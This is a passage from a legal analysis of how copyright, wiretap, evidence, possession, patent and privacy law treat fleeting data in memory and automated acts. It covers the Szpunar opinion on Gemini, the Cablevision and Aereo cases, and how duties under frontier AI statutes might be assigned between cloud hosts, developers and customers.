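Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had used Like Company's articles to train Gemini and because, in his view, training is not an online use of a press publication. He discussed the questions anyway and concluded that training a model on protected works involves acts of reproduction, which the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 directive generally permits. The exception covers automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and correlations. It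 lets a developer copy works it can lawfully access and keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires, so the time limit again depends on what the process needs.

The exception has conditions that Article 5(1) lacks. Cornelißen reports that, on Szpunar's reading, a developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or circumvent technical protection. Owners can also opt out, but for online material the opt-out must be machine-readable. Szpunar accepted robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may collect from a website, and thought a clause in the site's terms of use might suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

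The three-step test did not change Szpunar's mind about the exception, but he made some concessions that publishers could use. Schrepel (2026), who indexed the opinion point by point, notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar also thought that licensing works individually would involve considerable transaction costs.

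**The trained model.** Szpunar treated the finished model separately from training and the stages before it. A developer may copy millions of articles during training and still end up with weights from which nobody can recover any of them, so his general conclusion that training involves reproduction does not by itself make the finished model a copy. Whether a finished model is a copy was the question for the English High Court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). The CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), mentions the exception for training but gives no conclusion about the finished model. Anything in the opinion on that point belongs to its hypothetical part.

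**Copies made while fetching a page.** When a user asks Gemini about the news, its software can fetch current web pages and give their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The fetched text normally has to stay in a server's memory while the model works. Szpunar accepted that the process may involve technical reproductions of articles, which he said are "legally relevant or freely permitted" depending on the circumstances.

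According to the CJEU's press release, either of two circumstances is enough for the publisher's reproduction right to apply. The first is unlawful access, in particular if the chatbot gets around an effective technical barrier such as a paywall or a block on scraping. The second is an answer that reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, because the publisher has no monopoly on the news.

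Neither test depends on how long the fetched text stays in memory. The first resembles the lawful-source requirement in *Wullems*. The second is more unusual because it makes a copy's status depend on what happens after the system makes it. Suppose Gemini fetches the same article twice and handles the text identically, holding it for half a second each time. If the first answer condenses the facts and the second closely follows the article's phrasing, the publisher can object only in the second case.

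The publisher's own example shows how far this test might stretch. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The answer described a special pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, and reported that critics feared for the animals. Rijo writes that none of this was in the article, and Szpunar thought the example probably did not infringe. A chatbot that invents details is less likely to copy an author's expression.

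In Szpunar's view, a chatbot also generally makes an article available to the public if the article's expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it. A separate right covers that act. He considers the company behind the chatbot responsible for these uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. He also thinks a publisher does not implicitly agree to let chatbots reuse its articles by leaving them open to everyone.

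Schrepel criticises the economic reasoning behind this arrangement. Szpunar thought publishers would have a strong bargaining position because they could block scraping and chatbots need news. But he also noted that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. A chatbot that loses one publisher can turn to another, while the publisher may lose most of its readers. This objection applies especially to the access test, because a technical barrier protects only publishers that can withstand the loss of readers.

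### Does training reproduce works at all?

Legal scholars had disagreed about this before Szpunar gave his view. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argue that training cannot, as such, count as reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. They add that if it did count, the text and data mining exception would cover it. Google funded their study. They acknowledge that more empirical evidence on the technical steps of training would be valuable.

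Dornis and Lucchi argue in *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) that training may involve reproduction under Article 2. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, writing for Verfassungsblog (2025), thinks it typically does, because the system usually copies protected text into memory for analysis even if it does not keep the copy.

Part of the disagreement is about what "training" refers to. Bonadio and Guadamuz emphasise what ends up in the weights, while Hacker emphasises the text that passes through memory on the way. Both could be right about what they describe. In TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz accepts that training usually involves a reproduction, which he separates from whatever the model later produces. Hacker's argument seems stronger for the whole process, because Article 2 covers temporary and partial copies and a batch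 of training text will usually contain more than eleven consecutive words of an article.

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics that takes no funding from interested parties, urged the CJEU in May 2026 to be cautious about characterising a fast-changing technology. The judges can easily follow that advice if they accept that the training questions are hypothetical.

The answer matters in practice even if the exception would permit training anyway. If training reproduces nothing, a developer does not need the exception and can ignore its conditions, including publishers' right to opt out. A developer that streams its training text and never saves it could not deny making copies, though it might in the United States, but it could argue that Article 5(1) covers them. That article has no opt-out, and the preamble to the 2019 directive expressly preserves it for text and data mining.

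That developer could probably show that each batch was temporary, necessary to the process and deleted automatically. It would have more trouble with the condition on economic significance. A developer could say that it profits from the model and that the batches are worthless once the chips have processed them. A publisher could answer that the copies' entire value has gone into a product that lasts for years and competes with its articles. The 2012 *Infopaq* decision supports the developer if analysing text is the lawful use, because efficiency gains within a lawful use do not count as economic significance. But the CJEU has never applied the condition to anything like a trained model, and it tends to read the conditions strictly, which favours the publisher.

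### Copies that stay on a platform's servers

A second opinion from 2026 concerns copies that last for as long as a platform hosts them. It arose from a dispute between two Austrian collecting societies, AKM and Austro-Mechana, and the authority that supervises them. Article 17 of the 2019 directive makes large platforms responsible for works that their users upload and requires the platforms to seek the owners' permission. A platform has to store an uploaded video on its servers to show it.

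Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou advised on March 26, 2026 that these copies are reproductions and are not temporary, so Article 5(1) cannot exempt them. But according to IE-Forum's *Technisch noodzakelijke serverkopieën bij platforms zijn reproducties* (2026), he also concluded that platforms do not need separate permission for the technically necessary copies under Article 17. His approach helps platforms while accepting that copying occurred, and it stays much closer to the ordinary meaning of the words than Judge Niemeyer's treatment of hosted photographs in *CoStar*. Like Szpunar's opinion, Emiliou's only advises the judges.

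### One cached page under both systems

Suppose two consultants, one in Lyon and one in New York, open the same freely available news article. Routers hold pieces of it for a fraction of a second on the way. Each consultant reads it for ten minutes, and each browser then keeps the page in its disk cache for two weeks. A third consultant, in California, does the same with a version they know is pirated.

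| What holds the article | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A router, for a tenth of a second | Not a copy in the Second or Fourth Circuit | A copy if the piece is original enough, but exempt as part of a transmission |
| Working memory and screen, for ten minutes | Probably a copy, which the reader must justify by an implied licence or fair use | A copy, but exempt as transient |
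| The browser's disk cache, for two weeks | A copy, which the reader must justify in the same way | A copy, but exempt as incidental |
| The same cache, with a page the reader knows to be pirated | A copy, but possibly fair use | A copy, and not exempt |

Both readers can view lawful pages without infringing copyright. The reader in Lyon can rely on a CJEU decision about browser caches, while the reader in New York has to rely on an implied licence or on fair use, which courts decide case by case. American law is more favourable to companies for very short-lived copies, because it does not count them as copies and they need not satisfy any conditions.

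US and European law treat copies of pirated pages differently. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), users' browsers automatically cached photographs from websites that had posted them without permission. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the cached copies might otherwise infringe, but held that they would be fair use. Under *Wullems*, a European reader who knowingly opened such a page would lose the exemption.

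Changing how long a copy lasts also has different effects under American and European law. If a browser's makers cut its cache time from two weeks to a tenth of a second, an American court could well find that a cached page no longer counted as a copy. Under the European rule it would still be a copy. A lawful page would still be exempt, and a page the reader knew to be pirated would still need the owner's permission.

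## Whose act is an automated copy?

When a court finds that a machine made a copy, it still has to decide who is responsible. Copyright infringement in the United States is a strict liability offense, so the copyright owner need not prove that the defendant knew about the copy or meant any harm. Without some limit, this rule would make thousands of companies infringers because their equipment copies whatever passes through it.

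American judges found that limit in the volitional conduct requirement, which mainly decided LoopNet's case over the property photographs. The requirement began nine years earlier with a dispute over the writings of Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard.

### Hubbard's works on Usenet

Dennis Erlich, a Scientology minister turned critic, posted parts of Hubbard's works to a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide network of message boards. He dialled into a small bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home, and Klemesrud's computer reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. Software then automatically copied each message from Klemesrud's computer to Netcom's and on to Usenet servers around the world over a few hours. Klemesrud's system kept messages for three days and Netcom's for eleven.

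The copyright owners asked Klemesrud and Netcom to keep Erlich off their systems. Klemesrud asked for proof of ownership, which the owners refused to give, and Netcom said it could not shut out Erlich without shutting out Klemesrud's roughly 500 other users. The owners sued all three.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc.* (1995), Judge Whyte of the federal trial court in Northern California had no doubt that the stored messages were copies, because the Ninth Circuit's *MAI* decision bound him and the messages had stayed on the system for eleven days. But *MAI* had not settled who makes a copy when a system copies automatically. Peak's technicians had switched on their customers' computers, whereas Netcom had only installed and maintained a system that copied every message in the same way. Whyte compared Netcom to a photocopier owner who lets the public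 use the machine. Even under strict liability, he wrote, "there should still be some element of volition or causation".

The word "volition" is a little misleading, because Netcom wanted its servers to copy messages. It had no closer connection than that to the copying of Hubbard's works. Netcom did nothing after the owners complained, but Whyte held that whether a company made a copy cannot depend on whether somebody warned it to delete one. A warning could matter to contributory infringement, which is liability for helping someone else infringe, and he allowed that claim to continue.

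Whyte worried that the owners' theory would make every Usenet server that passed on Erlich's message an infringer. That is a good argument for protecting a network that carries everything alike, but less obviously one for protecting a company whose system exists to copy television programmes.

### The button on the remote control

Cablevision's buffers ran all the time, but its server recorded a programme to disk only when a subscriber chose it, using space reserved for that subscriber. The trial judge held that Cablevision had made these recordings, because it owned and ran the equipment, chose which channels subscribers could record and had a continuing relationship with them.

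The Second Circuit disagreed. The judges saw two possible causes of the copying: Cablevision had built and maintained a system that existed only to produce copies, and the subscriber had ordered it to copy a particular programme. The person who presses the button on a home video recorder makes the recording, and the judges thought it made no real difference that this recorder was in Cablevision's building. Cablevision chose the channels but not what they showed, so it had much less control than over its video-on-demand service, where it picked the programmes itself.

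The trial judge had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that assembles course packs for professors. The appeals judges rejected the comparison because a professor asks a human employee, who then operates the copier, while a subscriber gives a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. By that reasoning, if the shop replaced the employee with a touchscreen, it might no longer be making the copies, even though the professor would get the same course pack.

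The judges were willing to draw the line there because they thought contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection" for copyright owners. The studios had chosen to sue only for direct infringement. The judges also left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it should be directly liable even if someone else made it.

Copyright owners can now rely less on contributory liability. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, as shown by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued for keeping a broader test based on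 material contribution, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

The AI search company Perplexity has made both arguments. In February 2026 it asked a federal court in New York to dismiss claims by the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, arguing that users' queries, not "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", had produced the disputed answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims by Chicago Tribune* (2026) reports that by April it was also arguing that the *Cox* decision ruled out the contributory claims. If both arguments succeeded, the person who typed the question might be the only infringer left. The court does not appear to have ruled on them yet.

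Perplexity's comparison with a video recorder is open to doubt, because a video recorder adds nothing to the programme. A chatbot's developer chooses the training data and the model's general behaviour, and the user may not know that the answer copies anything. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats who made the copy as a question of fact. A user who asks an image generator for "elsa and anna from frozen" resembles a copy shop's customer, but in other cases the provider makes the choice that leads to infringement, or the provider and the user both do.

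### One antenna for each viewer

American copyright owners also control public performances of their works, which include transmissions "to the public" even if people receive them at different times. The studios argued that Cablevision would perform a programme publicly by playing recordings of it to many subscribers. The Second Circuit instead asked who could receive each transmission. Each subscriber could watch only the copy made at their own request, so each transmission could reach only one subscriber and the performance was not public. The judges warned that content delivery networks could not generally escape all copyright liability by making a separate copy for each customer.

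Aereo built a television service that fitted this holding closely. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a programme that was on the air, Aereo's server assigned one antenna to that subscriber alone, saved the programme in a personal folder and began streaming it a few seconds later. If two people watched the same programme, the system used two antennas and made two copies, although one of each could have served both. The lower courts accepted the design largely because of the Cablevision decision, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*.

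In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, thought the Copyright Act's text did not clearly show whether Aereo performed the programmes or only supplied equipment, so he relied on the Act's history. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which put antennas on hills and ran cables into people's homes, did not perform the programmes they carried. Congress overturned those decisions in 1976. Breyer reasoned that Aereo also performed the programmes, because it did much the same thing as those companies.

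Unlike the cable companies, which sent out their signals constantly, Aereo's system did nothing until a subscriber clicked. Breyer wrote that cable viewers had also chosen their programmes, by turning a knob, and that the difference was "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike".

He dealt with the separate copies in the same way. A subscriber has no reason to care whether a programme arrives from one large antenna or a small personal one, and if Aereo's design avoided copyright liability, cable companies could avoid it too by adopting the design. He concluded that a company performs a programme to the public when it sends that programme to many people, however many separate transmissions it uses.

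Breyer tried to keep the decision narrow. He observed that a car dealership provides cars to the public, but a parking valet, who returns cars to their owners, does not. A service that gives people access to works they already own might therefore fall outside the rule. He left remote recorders and cloud computing for later cases and accepted that a user's choices might matter for other kinds of service.

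In dissent, Justice Scalia accused the majority of replacing a clear test with a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard. He argued that volitional conduct usually depends on who selects the content. Netflix performs the films it offers because it selects them, while a copy shop's customers bring their own material. He compared Aereo to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card" because its subscribers could pick anything on the air.

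Scalia objected that businesses could not plan around the majority's standard. If it covered only live television, Aereo could escape it by making subscribers wait until each broadcast had ended. If it covered every service that records broadcasts at a user's command, it would catch the remote recorders that the majority said it was not deciding. That left courts to judge case by case, and he predicted it would take years, perhaps decades, to learn which automated systems were covered. He shared the majority's feeling that Aereo's conduct ought not to be allowed, and noted that the networks still had other claims against it. But he thought it was the role of "good lawyers to identify and exploit" any loopholes in the Act, and the role of Congress to close them.

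### Planning around a rule

The Cablevision judges and Scalia used rules about mechanism, which depend on who gave which command and what the machine did in response. An engineer can design a system to fit such a rule. Breyer used a rule about function, which depends on what a service does for its users. Rearranging the antennas did not help Aereo under his rule, but Aereo could hardly have known beforehand that he would apply it.

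Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity because the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking statute. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

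Ropes & Gray advised AI companies that an assistant is less likely to cause problems under the statute if the user's device remains the point of contact, and that one working directly from the company's servers might be treated differently. A shopper might not notice the difference, and Amazon might not either if the purchases looked the same.

The rule is not wholly predictable either. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that a software provider might become the responsible actor if it did enough to help its users, but nobody knows how much is enough. The Second Circuit left the same question open in *Cablevision*. Rules about mechanism become harder to apply as a company does more.

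### Who runs the model on the cloud host's machines?

Before the cloud host in the running example can answer the French customer's question, someone has to load the developer's weights into the host's chips. If one of the host's engineers does it, the host has made the working copy, much as Peak's technicians did. If the developer gives the command through the host's control panel and software carries it out, the developer has made the copy under Cablevision's reasoning.

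A statute that put security duties on whoever loads the weights would therefore be easy to evade. The host could replace its engineer with a control panel, and the duty would pass to the developer, even though the weights would be in the same building and just as easy to steal.

Read strictly, the Cablevision decision makes the customer responsible for the activations and the key-value cache, because the customer's question triggers the steps that create them. This is a strange result when the customer has never heard of either. Scalia's version of the test is more useful here because it looks at who selected the content, and someone other than the customer chose the model. A host that rents out empty machines would resemble a copy shop, while one that offers a catalogue of models it has picked would be closer to Netflix.

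Under Breyer's approach, a court would ask what the host does for the people it serves. A host that stores the weights and returns them only to the developer is like the valet. A host that sells the model's answers to strangers under its own name is like the dealership, regardless of who loaded the weights. The host in the example falls between them, since it serves strangers but only on the developer's behalf. Breyer could compare Aereo with the early cable companies, which Congress had already brought under the Copyright Act. A judge deciding a case about a cloud host would have no such precedent, and might as reasonably compare the host to a landlord as to a broadcaster.

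Hosts could also try the separate-copy strategy again. Suppose a statute regulated anyone who offers a frontier model "to the public", and a court asked, as the Second Circuit did, who could receive each transmission. The host could give every customer a separate copy of the weights, so that only one customer could receive each transmission. The example's one-terabyte model needs at least six chips, so a thousand customers would need at least six thousand. That would be expensive, but Aereo used a similar design, with a warehouse of tiny antennas assigned to individual viewers. Breyer's reasoning would defeat the scheme, because each customer would be getting the same service as before.

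### Who trains when the customer presses the button?

Some AI companies sell training as an automatic service. A customer uploads examples, picks one of the provider's models and starts the training, and the provider's software adjusts the model's weights on the provider's chips. The American frontier AI texts define developers by training, so it matters whether the customer or the provider trained the adjusted model.

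The reasoning in Cablevision suggests that the customer did the training, because the customer gave the command that the system carried out. If the customer instead emailed the examples to one of the provider's engineers, who then started an identical job, the provider would have done the training, just as the shop made the course packs. The data, chips and finished weights would be the same in both cases.

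Attributing an automated act to the customer who triggers it could make a statute both too broad and easy to evade. If the statute treated every change to a frontier model's weights as training, a dental practice that uploaded a few hundred appointment messages to fine-tune one could become a frontier developer. A large developer could avoid being treated as the party that trained its next model by letting an independent customer start the training run. A court might prevent this by taking up the question the Second Circuit left open and holding that the developer's contribution was too great to ignore, but nobody could know beforehand how great a contribution would be enough.

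A court that looked at function would ask who did the things that make a developer worth regulating, such as deciding what the model learns and controlling who may use it. A company that rents ten thousand chips for three months, runs its own software and takes the weights away is the developer, even if the provider's staff started the machines. The dental practice is not the developer, especially if the adjusted model never leaves the provider's servers. The case is hard when a customer supplies a very large dataset and pays for the whole run, but the provider supplies the training method and keeps the weights.

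A court could decide that both companies trained the model, just as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* allows that a user and a provider may both infringe directly. If the court had to pick one, the choice would matter more than it did in the Cablevision case, where the studios could still have sued for contributory infringement. If a safety statute regulates only the company that trains and has no rule about those who help, the other company would have no duties under it.

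## Fleeting data in interception, evidence, possession and privacy law

Copyright judges ask whether data in memory is a copy. Judges in wiretap, evidence, criminal, patent and privacy cases have dealt with data that lasts just as briefly, and have often treated the same kind of memory differently, usually because each law protects something different. Data held in RAM for half a second may not harm an author's market, but may still be there long enough for somebody to read a private message.

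### E-mail that stopped on its way

Interloc ran an online listing service for rare books and gave its dealers e-mail addresses. According to prosecutors, in January 1998 its vice president, Bradford Councilman, had the mail server reprogrammed to copy every message from Amazon before delivering it to the dealer. Interloc employees read thousands of these messages, hoping for a commercial advantage. Prosecutors charged Councilman with conspiring to violate the federal Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intercept an "electronic communication".

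E-mail passes through a series of computers, each of which stores the message, determines where to send it next and forwards it, usually in well under a second. Both sides agreed that the messages were in RAM, on a hard disk or both whenever Interloc's software handled them. Councilman argued that the messages were therefore in storage, and that the Act did not cover stored e-mail.

Councilman had some support in the text. In 1986 Congress added "any electronic storage" to the Act's definition of voice calls but not to its separate definition of electronic communications. Congress also defined electronic storage to include "any temporary, intermediate storage" that is incidental to transmission. In 2004 a panel of the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, accepted his argument by two votes to one, according to the case digest Internet Library. The privacy group EPIC objected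 in its *United States v. Councilman* that an e-mail's protection would then depend on whether it was moving between servers or had paused on one.

The full First Circuit reheard the case and reversed by five votes to two in *United States of America v. Bradford C. Councilman* (2005). Judge Lipez gave little weight to the missing words. Congress had revised an older definition for voice calls but written the one for electronic communications from scratch, with four listed exceptions, and storage was not among them. The legislative history indicated that Congress had added the storage clause late, to protect voicemail, and nobody in Congress had suggested it would affect e-mail. On Councilman's reading, messages would "briefly cease to be electronic communications for very short intervals" and then become communications again. The court held that "electronic communication" includes "transient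 electronic storage that is intrinsic to the communication process".

The Stored Communications Act protects stored messages but largely exempts the company that provides the e-mail service. The Wiretap Act's exemption for providers is much narrower, covering only what is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's property. If a pause of less than a second had turned the messages into stored data, Interloc could probably have read its customers' mail without breaking either law.

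Judge Torruella, dissenting, thought Congress had left a gap that only Congress could fill. He wrote that the government had tried "to fish with a net that has holes in it". He argued that customers could protect themselves through their contracts with e-mail providers, and that Councilman had no fair warning that his conduct was a crime, since every other court to consider the issue had reached the opposite conclusion from the majority. The point about warning is serious in a criminal case, but the majority's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, because every e-mail spends part of its journey in some computer's memory and is often easiest to copy there.

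The decision covers messages still on their way. The court expressly left open whether someone can "intercept" a message after it has arrived.

### Six hours in a server's RAM

In a California case, film studios sued the operators of a website that helped people find torrent files for downloading films from one another. To hold the operators responsible, the studios had to show that visitors had requested torrent files for the studios' films. The website's servers held each request in RAM for up to six hours, and the operators kept no log. A magistrate judge ordered them to start saving the requested file names, the times of the requests and a masked version of each visitor's internet address.

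In *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell* (2007), the operators objected that data is "stored" only if somebody keeps it for later retrieval. Judge Cooper of the US District Court for the Central District of California rejected this. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what parties must hand over before trial, covers data in any medium "from which information can be obtained". The operators could copy the requests out of RAM, so the requests were stored, however briefly.

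She also relied on the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MAI*. She reasoned that if a program in RAM lasts long enough to meet copyright law's express duration requirement, data in RAM must satisfy Rule 34, which has no such requirement. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because the *MAI* court never established how long the program had stayed in memory. But she did not need *MAI*, because Rule 34 exists to get evidence to the court, and a record that will disappear in six hours may prove as much as one on paper.

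This broad definition worried people outside the case. The digital rights group EFF (2009) argued in a brief that virtually every digital device depends on transient data in RAM. If all of it counts as stored information, a company that expects a lawsuit might fear that it has to record everything its computers do. Judge Cooper replied that her ruling put no burden on anyone else. The operators had to save one small set of data, and only after a court had considered its relevance, the cost of saving it and the lack of any other source. A commentary on LLRX, a legal research site, also said that the ruling might apply only in narrow circumstances. Under Rule 34, as under the European copyright rule, nearly everything falls within the definition and the limits come afterwards.

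A month before the magistrate judge's hearing, the operators hired an outside company, Panther, whose servers began receiving the visitors' requests, so the data no longer entered the operators' own RAM. The magistrate judge found that the operators still controlled the data because they could switch the requests back at any time. If the duty had depended on whose RAM held the data, the operators could have ended it by contracting with a supplier.

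Finally, the operators argued that saving the requests would violate the Wiretap Act. Judge Cooper disagreed because the requests were in electronic storage, and under Ninth Circuit precedent even a few seconds of storage takes a communication outside the Act. So after 2005 a provider that secretly copied a customer's e-mail during a brief pause on its server could be guilty of interception in Boston but not in Los Angeles.

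### Files a computer saves without its owner's knowledge

Criminal possession normally requires knowledge, however long the data lasts. In *People v Kent* (2012), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered whether a college professor possessed a web page containing illegal images of children. His browser had automatically saved the page in its cache, and prosecutors had no evidence that he knew the browser did this.

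The court held that to convict someone of possessing a cached file, prosecutors must prove at least that the person knew the file was there. For an image that appeared on the screen, they must prove an act of control beyond looking at it, such as printing, saving or downloading it. The court reversed the convictions that rested on the cached page but upheld those for files the professor had deliberately saved and later deleted.

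Under this test, a file can stay on someone's disk for weeks without that person possessing it. An automatically cached file may still be evidence that the person viewed the page earlier, which can help show that they did not open an illegal site by accident.

The court reasoned that people cannot knowingly possess something they do not know exists, and that the legislature had not made viewing a crime. The judges noted that Congress had amended the federal statute in 2008 to cover anyone who "knowingly accesses" such material "with intent to view" it. New York's legislature added similar words later in 2012. Courts in several other states had reached the same result without new legislation, by treating a person who deliberately calls up an image as controlling it.

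The knowledge-and-control test protects people from criminal liability for what their computers do without their knowledge. It would work less well for a company with duties to keep something secure, because the company could escape those duties by deliberately not finding out what its machines held.

### Signals that nobody can patent

Petrus Nuijten invented a way to hide extra data, such as a copyright notice, in a sound or video signal with less distortion. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allowed his claims to the method, to a device that carries it out and to a storage medium holding the finished signal, but refused his claim to the signal itself.

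American law allows patents only on processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter. In *In re Petrus A.C.M. Nuijten* (2007), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held by two votes to one that a signal passing through a wire or the air is none of these. A signal is physical and made by people, so "manufacture" came closest. But the majority read that word to mean a tangible article, and it described the energy carrying a signal as "fleeting" and without "any semblance of permanence". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Arner, 2008, *Supreme Court Denies Petition for Certiorari in Nuijten v. Dudas*).

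In dissent, Judge Linn disagreed with the majority about how long a signal lasts. The majority looked at the signal's energy, which is gone in an instant. Linn replied that a signal lasts as long as its transmission, which for a film may be hours, and compared it to a fountain, whose pattern stays the same while the water in it changes. He also cited an earlier ruling that chemical compounds can be patentable even if they are unstable and exist only briefly. A year later, the Second Circuit faced much the same choice with Cablevision's buffers and, like the majority, considered how long each piece of data lasted separately.

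The decision caused trouble for ordinary software patents, many of which claimed a "computer readable medium" containing a program. Patent examiners must give a claim its broadest reasonable meaning, which for that phrase could include a passing signal. The USPTO notice *Subject Matter Eligibility of Computer Readable Media* (2010) suggested that applicants add the word "non-transitory". Writing "storage medium" was not a safe alternative. Crouch (2013) reported that the USPTO's appeal board had rejected an IBM claim to a "machine readable storage medium" because the phrase could still cover signals, and that the office had made that ruling precedential.

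Patent lawyers use "non-transitory" to mean that a medium is tangible and not a signal, however long it keeps its data. Harness IP's *Regarding Beauregarding* quotes a patent that defines the term this way. RAM is therefore non-transitory in a patent claim, even if the data in it disappears after a tenth of a second. In copyright law, "transitory" refers to time, so the same data in the same RAM may last for only a transitory duration. A legislature that borrowed the patent phrase to exclude short-lived copies would instead exclude signals in cables and include every copy in RAM.

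### Number plates and faces deleted at once

Police in Bavaria used hidden readers to record the number plates of passing cars, with the place, time and direction of travel, and checked the plates against police records. If there was no match, the system deleted the data automatically and no officer saw it. A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the courts to stop the police from recording his plates. Germany's highest administrative court ruled against him because it thought that checking a plate and immediately deleting it did not affect his rights.

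The German Federal Constitutional Court had taken a similar view in *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), when it struck down the number-plate laws of two other states. It abandoned that view in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). The court held that recording and checking a plate interferes with a driver's right to informational self-determination, a constitutional right to control one's personal data, even if there is no match and the system deletes the data immediately.

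The judges' main reason was that checking every plate was the point of the operation, and each driver could continue unhindered only because the police records contained nothing relevant. By contrast, they saw no interference where a system picks up data untargeted and for purely technical reasons, then deletes it at once, anonymously and without any official interest in it. A speed camera that photographs only speeding cars does not interfere with other drivers' rights either, because it never records their plates.

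Immediate deletion still mattered to whether the interference was justified. The judges found that it made the interference significantly less serious, as did the fact that number plates are visible to everyone. But the checks were secret and affected large numbers of people who had given no reason for suspicion. The judges concluded that the police could use the readers only to protect interests of at least considerable weight, and that parts of the Bavarian law did not meet this standard.

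Police in South Wales used cameras to scan up to 50 faces a second in crowds and compare their measurements with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. They may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments. The system deleted the measurements immediately, along with the image if there was no match, but the police kept the ordinary video for 31 days. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had been within range of the cameras in Cardiff once on a shopping street and once at a protest.

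The trial court held in 2019 that the facial recognition scans engaged Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because it is enough that the police capture, store and process biometric data "even momentarily". It nevertheless found the scans lawful. The Court of Appeal disagreed about their lawfulness in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), and its order declares that the scans engaged Article 8 and were not "in accordance with the law". The law firm Gowling WLG explains in *Facial recognition* that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

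Bridges lost on one point, his argument that the trial court should have weighed the combined effect on everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal held that an interference that is negligible for one person does not become weightier because many others experience it too. The German judges, by contrast, had counted the large number of drivers against the police. The British approach makes it easier to justify very brief acts that affect many people, such as scanning half a million faces for a fraction of a second each.

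The deletion also destroyed the evidence, so the police could not check whether their system had ever processed Bridges's face. They accepted for practical reasons that it had captured his image, but a less cooperative defendant could have made him prove it.

### How much a law's purpose explains

Suppose a mail server in New York holds a message in RAM for half a second. Under the Second Circuit's test, the server has not made a copy. If a court follows *Councilman*, someone who secretly diverts the message at that moment has intercepted it. A judge could order the server's owner to start saving such messages as evidence. If the message contains an illegal picture, an owner who doesn't know about it does not possess the picture.

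Copyright, interception, evidence and possession law treat fleeting data differently mostly because they serve different purposes. A copy stored for half a second is no usable substitute for a book or a film, but a program can duplicate a private letter in that time. Evidence is useful if somebody can capture it, and punishing people for possession makes little sense if they did not know they had the item.

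Statutory purpose does not explain every outcome. The First and Ninth Circuits disagreed about the same Wiretap Act because they gave different weight to the words Congress had left out. The German court reversed its own view in ten years under the same constitutional right. In *Kent*, the purpose of the statute, which the judges described as eradicating child pornography, would have favoured conviction, but they put the ordinary meaning of "possess" first, as courts tend to do when someone may go to prison.

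### Counting the same act thousands of times

After deciding that a statute covers a brief event, a court may also have to decide whether each repetition is a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required its Illinois employees to scan a fingerprint to see their pay slips and use its computers, and an outside company checked each scan. Since 2008 the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints. White Castle did not ask Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, for consent until 2018. When she sued, the company argued that her claim had arisen with the first scan after the Act took effect and that she had sued years too late.

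In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a company violates the Act every time it scans a fingerprint or sends one to an outside company without consent. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "collect" and "capture". The system had to capture Cothron's fingerprint again each time to compare it with the one on file. The dissenting judges thought she had lost control of her fingerprint only once, since later scans gave White Castle nothing new.

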